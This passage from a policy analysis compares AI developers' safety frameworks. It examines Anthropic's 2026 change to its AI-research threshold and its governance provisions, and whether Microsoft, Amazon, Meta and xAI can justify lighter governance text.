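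The timing of the change is harder to defend. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it now publishes regular reports on the risks of all its deployed models. But an outsider would expect to see much the same sequence of events if a company had moved a threshold because a model was about to reach it.

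The provisions had some effect. Anthropic announced the change, explained it at length and kept its compliance officer, anonymous reporting channel and yearly third-party review of procedure. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Critics could debate the change within days because Anthropic had disclosed it. xAI's new text in June included no such explanation.

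Dropping the pause was also a deliberate decision by Anthropic's leaders rather than drift in the usual sense, and no officer or reporting channel could be expected to stop a decision the board supported. An earlier and much smaller change looks more like drift. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it took effect under the strictest approval rules of any of the seven companies.

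This weakens the conclusion but does not overturn it. Thin provisions leave a company more exposed to a gradual loosening of its commitments that nobody decides on or notices. They make less difference to whether a company keeps a burdensome promise once its leaders want to drop it. Only an outside body with the power to refuse the change could prevent this.

### Do weaker models justify a lighter text?

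A company with few models, or models well behind the best, might reasonably say that it does not need measures as extensive as Anthropic's. A board committee that spends years reviewing harmless models, for example, may get used to approving them, the habit Vaughan described. But this is a much stronger reason to omit tests and safeguards than to omit governance provisions. Naming a responsible officer and letting staff report breaches cost little, and both need to be in place before a model becomes dangerous. A yearly outside audit, however, is expensive and can wait until a model approaches a threshold.

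The defence fits Microsoft best. Microsoft describes MAI-Thinking-1, the general-purpose model it opened to public preview in August 2026, as medium-sized, and many of its products also run on other developers' models. But limited resources are not much of an excuse for leaving out who must approve a change to its framework, since Microsoft's staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026.

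Amazon could have made the same defence fairly convincingly in 2025, when outside testers found that its Nova models had not crossed the thresholds they examined. The defence is less convincing after the radiological finding on a later Nova model, and Amazon should update its framework before it releases its new frontier model.

Meta cannot use this defence because it rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before adding safeguards. It has not really tried to use it, since its governance text is the most detailed of the four companies'.

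The capability-based defence is weakest for xAI, which has the thinnest framework of the four companies. Its models are capable enough for it to be included in the Future of Life Institute's index, which leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. xAI also promises a yearly risk assessment, which would make little sense if it thought those models posed no serious risk.
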